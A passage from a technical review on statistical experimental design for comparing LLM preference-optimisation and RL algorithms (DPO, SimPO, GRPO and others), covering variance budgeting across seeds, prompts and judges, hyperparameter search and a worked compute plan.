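| Ceiling | 0.610 | 0.645 |

The curves cross at around 28,000 GPU-hours under this assumption. Larger batches also slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

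The loss function's effect on the ceiling depended on the rest of the recipe. In early experiments, the CISPO loss had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, another relative of GRPO. After Khatri and colleagues improved the rest of the recipe, switching back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same and mainly slowed training. Comparing the two losses only in the first recipe would have greatly overstated how much the choice between them mattered in the improved one.

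Extrapolation also requires a stable run that has already been training for some time. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, which is more than six times the compute of Li's entire study. Their version of the GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted before then would not have predicted the failure.

A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fitted both a saturation curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two 200-step runs, then continued training to 350 steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. A good early fit therefore did not show whether a run was near its ceiling. Predictions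 were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning tests.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also conclude that most runs are too short to identify a ceiling. They pretrained models of 5M to 1B parameters on chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. Those pretrained on more games also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1B language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A weakly pretrained proxy may therefore start lower and learn more slowly, but the study used only one algorithm, so it can't show whether this changes how algorithms rank.

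### Short runs, strong starting models and rewards that peak

Offline preference optimisation usually ends before a researcher could fit such a curve. Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps and had about 75 points for their longest fit. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs had 478 steps per epoch, so the same schedule would give four points per epoch. Testing more often would add points, but these can be misleading when the learning rate falls during training. A checkpoint halfway through a long run has had a higher learning rate than a complete run of half the length, so its score doesn't show what the shorter run would achieve. Khatri and colleagues avoided this by keeping the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up.

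Pretraining data determine most of what a model knows, so a bad dataset can do lasting damage that is visible even in a small model. Preference optimisation algorithms all start from the same capable model and change it much less, so the differences between them are smaller. *DataDecide*'s 80% is therefore probably too optimistic for choosing between DPO and its closest variants, even if small models preserve their true order.

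Online algorithms add a further difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that their training data change as the model changes, whereas pretraining data stay fixed. Two algorithms that start with the same prompts soon learn from different responses, so an early lead can grow or disappear for reasons that don't arise when ranking fixed datasets.

The saturation curve also assumes that performance never falls. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers and training remains stable, but a model can overoptimise a learned reward. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, a saturation curve fitted to the learned reward would have predicted further improvement while the gold reward was falling.

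## Dividing a fixed budget between seeds, settings, prompts and model sizes

A simple formula gives the combined noise from training runs, prompts, decoding and the judge. With rough values for each source, a researcher can estimate before training how small a gap an experiment could detect and where extra spending would help most.

### The variance of an estimated lead

Suppose a researcher trains algorithms A and B with $R$ seeds each and tests all the models on the same $n$ prompts. Each model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, and the judge gives $J$ verdicts on each response. The estimated lead $\hat D$ is A's average win rate minus B's, and its variance is

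$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{dec}}^2}{RnK} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{RnKJ}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of a recipe's true win rate between training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much A's lead varies from prompt to prompt. The other two terms cover chance in the sampled responses and the judge's random errors. (Individual runs also differ in which prompts they answer well. The formula counts this with decoding, although extra responses to the same prompt don't reduce it.)

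| Extra spending | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| More training seeds | Run-to-run noise, decoding noise, random judge errors |
| More prompts | Prompt noise, decoding noise, random judge errors |
| More responses per prompt | Decoding noise, random judge errors |
| More verdicts per response | Random judge errors |
| Several different judges | Random judge errors and part of the judges' bias |

More prompts can't remove run-to-run noise, because $n$ does not appear in the first term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1.5 points, close to the spread between SimPO runs on Mistral. By Wang's rule, the other terms add up to about 2,500 squared points per prompt when win rates are near 50%. Assume 500 of these come from the prompts and 2,000 from decoding and the judge.

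| Seeds per algorithm | Prompts | Verdicts per algorithm | Standard error of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.1 |
| 10 | The same 800 for every seed | 8,000 | 1.2 |
| 10 | A different 800 for each seed | 8,000 | 0.9 |

The last row needs no more judging than the one above it. Both algorithms still answer the same prompts within each seed, but the ten seeds together cover 8,000 prompts instead of 800. Using different prompts for each seed also simplifies the analysis, because the spread between runs then includes every source of error except the judge's bias. When every run uses the same prompts, the spread leaves out prompt noise, so a t-test across runs doesn't account for it.

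The best number of prompts per run depends on prices. Let $V$ be the 2,500 above, $c$ the price of a training run and $q$ the price of testing one prompt. For a fixed total budget, the standard error is smallest at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{V\,c}{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\,q}}$$

If a small run costs $1, as Li's 1.5B DPO runs did, and a verdict costs 0.4 cents, this gives about 370 prompts. If an 8B run costs $50, it gives about 2,600.

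### Measuring the parts in a pilot

Variance-components analysis estimates these terms from a small crossed experiment. The researcher trains models with several different seeds, then tests each model several times on the same prompts. The spread between tests of one model measures evaluation noise. Subtracting this noise from the spread between models leaves the spread due to training.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared small agents with and without memory that had to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 seeds of each type and tested every agent on 64 maps, then repeated the tests three times with new random choices of action. The agents with memory led by 25 points, and evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance of that lead between seeds.

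Detecting a true lead of 5 points would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per agent and 36 with three. The extra evaluations helped little because most of the variance came from training. They helped much more with a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had learned the task, where evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance. With that measure, three evaluations cut the seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. These figures apply only to that grid world, but the same method would work for DPO and its variants.

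Without repeated tests of the same model, evaluation noise is easy to mistake for training noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested fixed models three times each on 83 competition problems and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points. Three independent training runs of its method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so evaluation noise alone could explain that spread.

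### Spending on judges

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another. When one judge scored one response per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. That figure overstates the problem when comparing two models, because a strict judge lowers both scores. The variance between judges was 0.43 for Gemini 3 Flash's score but about 0.06 for its lead over GPT-5.2. The choice of judge can still change the winner. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini on the ten-point scale, while the other four judges put Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19.

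Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the responses and the number of calls stays the same. With five calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

Judging a response to a new prompt is usually more useful than judging the same response again, because repeated verdicts reduce only the judge's random errors, whereas a new prompt also reduces prompt and decoding noise. If prompts are scarce, repeated verdicts should go to the responses that the judge scores least consistently. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of calls among responses whose scores are unequally noisy. For estimating an average score, the standard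 statistical method is to make the number of calls for each response proportional to the standard deviation of its scores.

### Vary everything between repeats, and match it between algorithms

Repeated runs help less if they have something in common. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of an average of $k$ runs whose scores have variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$:

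$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,v$$

The second term doesn't shrink towards zero as $k$ grows. If $\rho$ is 0.2, even an unlimited number of runs is only as good as five independent ones. Hyperparameters often cause this correlation, because all $k$ runs share the settings chosen by one search, and a search with another seed might have chosen different ones.

Fully independent repeats would need a new hyperparameter search for each run. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this ideal with designs that search only once, on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs gave as much information as about two ideal repeats at most. When everything except the search varied, including the data split and order, 100 runs gave as much information as between 2 and 100 ideal repeats, depending on the task. The single-search design took 21 hours,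 compared with 1,070 for the ideal. The equivalent in preference optimisation is to change the data order, the sample of training pairs, the test prompts and the decoding seed together in each repeat.

Within a repeat, all the algorithms can share these random choices. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. If one data order happens to suit both DPO and IPO, its effect cancels in their difference, and the first term of the variance becomes $2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2(1-\rho)/R$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two algorithms' scores across seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that this makes $r$ runs worth $r/(1-\rho)$ independent ones, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy with and without a basic income. (Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing, but they overstate its benefit by giving the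 unpaired standard deviation as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$. It should be $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$.)

The size of $\rho$ is almost unknown for preference optimisation. In the three new seeds that Cho and colleagues ran, GAPO led SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, which implies a correlation of 0.99. A paired test of the lead gives p = 0.016, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.04. But if Li's corrected scores are listed in seed order, the correlation between DPO and SimPO there is −0.98. Three seeds are far too few to estimate a correlation. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) notes, for factory and call-centre simulations, that the only way to measure the benefit of common random numbers is to repeat the experiment without them.

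Pairing also has a small statistical disadvantage, because a paired test has half the degrees of freedom of an unpaired one. With three seeds, the gap must be 4.3 standard errors to be significant in a paired test, compared with 2.8 in an unpaired test, so pairing helps only if $\rho$ is above about 0.6. With ten seeds, it helps if $\rho$ is above about 0.14.

### Searching without discarding the winner

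Random search makes it easy to give each algorithm the same number of trials, however many hyperparameters it has. Twenty trials have an 88% chance of including at least one from the best tenth of the search range ($1-0.9^{20}$), though the range still has to suit the algorithm.

Successive halving tries to save compute by stopping poor trials early. It works as follows:

1. Start many settings and train each for a short time.
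2. Score them and drop the worse half.
3. Continue training the rest, with the same total compute as in the previous round.
4. Repeat until one setting remains.

In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) typically reached similar accuracy to standard methods about ten times faster. They also showed that if two settings' losses converge to $\nu_1 < \nu_2$, an early comparison is certain to rank them correctly once each loss stays within $(\nu_2-\nu_1)/2$ of its final value. For settings with nearly equal final losses, this may not happen until training is almost over, and nobody knows in advance how fast a loss will converge.

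Successive halving can discard the eventual winner if the learning curves cross after the first cut. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for standard classifiers, tested this on two groups of five classifiers. Successive halving almost always picked the best or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) argues for discarding neural networks after one epoch. But a preference optimisation run usually lasts only one epoch, so this doesn't justify stopping a tenth of the way through.

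Stopping runs early is also risky in preference optimisation because a high learning rate or a low $\beta$ can give a fast start followed by over-optimisation. It is safer to train every setting to the end, drop the worst and run the others with more seeds. This saves less compute, but learning curves that cross can no longer distort the ranking. Each new run is another independent measurement of a setting's average score, so the ranking becomes more reliable with every round.

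### Separate prompts for choosing and reporting

The best setting from a search owes part of its score to luck, so the researcher needs to test it again with new seeds and new prompts. This requires three separate sets of prompts, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final result.

Reveron-Fonseca kept tuning strictly separate from testing, using three seeds only to choose learning rates and excluding them from all later comparisons. The final test used 64 new maps, selected without running any agent on them. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the analysis before opening this set, and the software blocked reopening it with a different analysis. Two types of agent added later were tested on the same maps, and the paper labels those results exploratory.

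### A design with 200 small runs and 10 large ones

Suppose a researcher has the budget for 200 runs of a 1.5B model and 10 of an 8B model, and wants to compare DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. The noise at both sizes is as assumed above, and the judge compares each response with one from the SFT model.

First, each algorithm gets 20 random settings with one seed each, for 80 runs in total. The trained models all answer the same 400 prompts. At this stage, two settings must truly differ by about 9 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the search can reliably rule out only bad settings. If all 20 settings were equally good, the top scorer would look about 4 points better than it really is.

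Next, the five best settings of each algorithm get two more seeds, each with 400 new prompts. This takes 40 runs, and the setting with the highest average over its three runs becomes the algorithm's finalist. The finalist will probably still not be the best setting, but it should be only slightly worse.

The last 80 small runs test each finalist on 20 new seeds. Each seed has its own 400 prompts, shared by all four algorithms, so this stage uses 8,000 prompts that the search did not use. The standard error of a lead is now 0.73 points.

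The two best algorithms go on to the 8B model. Four runs test both algorithms at two learning rates each. Six more runs repeat each algorithm at its better rate with three new seeds, using 4,000 further prompts.

| Stage | Runs | Comparison | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80 small | Two settings, 1 seed each | 9.2 |
| Repeats | 40 small | Two settings, 3 seeds each | 5.3 |
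| Finalists | 80 small | Two algorithms, 20 seeds each | 2.2 (2.8 after correcting for six pairs) |
| Learning rate | 4 large | Two rates, 1 seed each | 7.2 |
| Final test | 6 large | Two algorithms, 3 seeds each | 5.0 |

At the prices used above, training costs about $700 and judging about $435. The design needs 13,200 prompts that are not in the training data. A dataset the size of UltraFeedback is large enough to supply them.

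Papers often claim gains of 1 to 4 points. The next table shows how many runs each algorithm needs for an 80% chance of detecting gaps of that size, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

| True gap (points) | Runs with 400 prompts each | Runs with unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 23 | 10 |
| 1 | 87 | 37 |

The 20 small runs per finalist are enough to detect gaps of 3 or 4 points and nearly enough for 2, but they would miss a 1-point gap about three times in four. The large runs can't detect any gap of 1 to 4 points with 80% power. If the true lead at 8B is 3 points, three seeds per algorithm will give a significant result only about 40% of the time, but they will put the right algorithm ahead about 99% of the time. The large runs are therefore a good check on whether a clear lead at 1.5B has reversed at 8B.

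Skipping the learning-rate runs would allow five seeds each and lower the final figure from 5.0 to about 3.4 points. This is not worthwhile if the best rate changes with model size, because a badly chosen rate can easily reduce performance by more than the gap between two algorithms. Running all four algorithms at 8B with two seeds each would use eight runs and raise the figure to about 6.

### The case against heavy replication

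Each repeated run uses budget that could have tested another model, dataset or explanation. Reveron-Fonseca's 30 seeds were enough to establish that agents with memory did better, but more seeds could not have shown why. A new comparison showed that an agent without memory came within 3.3 points of those with memory once it was told how much of the episode had passed, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how much time had passed.

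*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) covers DPO and GRPO across several model sizes, model families, tasks and budgets, mostly with one seed per condition and a check with three seeds. It argues that error bars for the whole sweep would take much more compute without changing its qualitative conclusions. Relying mostly on one seed is reasonable here because the paper looks for broad ranges of near-optimal budget splits and counts a split as good if it comes within a tolerance such as 10%. The same design is less suited to a claim that SimPO beats DPO by 2 points, which has no such tolerance.

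The budget can also be too small to run enough seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Their budget covered neither, so they relied on measures that barely changed between seeds.

When the claim is general, the variance formula favours adding settings over adding seeds. Suppose A's lead over B varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points. Twenty seeds on one dataset then estimate the average lead across datasets with a standard error of 3.1 points, nearly all of it from the choice of dataset. One run on each of 20 datasets gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

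Those 20 single runs are still replication, but they support only a claim about the average across datasets. The standard error on any one dataset remains 3.3 points, so a table of single runs can't show which algorithm suits which dataset. Adding a dataset also takes more runs than adding a seed, because each algorithm needs tuning again. If tuning takes $m$ runs per algorithm, the best number of seeds per dataset is $\sqrt{m\,v_{\text{pair}}/\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}$, where $v_{\text{pair}}$ is the variance of the lead from a single pair of runs (10.75 squared points in the small-run design) and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the 3 points above. With ten tuning runs, this is three or four seeds, and 200 runs would cover nearly four datasets. For a team choosing an algorithm for its own data, the 20 seeds are the better use of the budget, because only one dataset matters.
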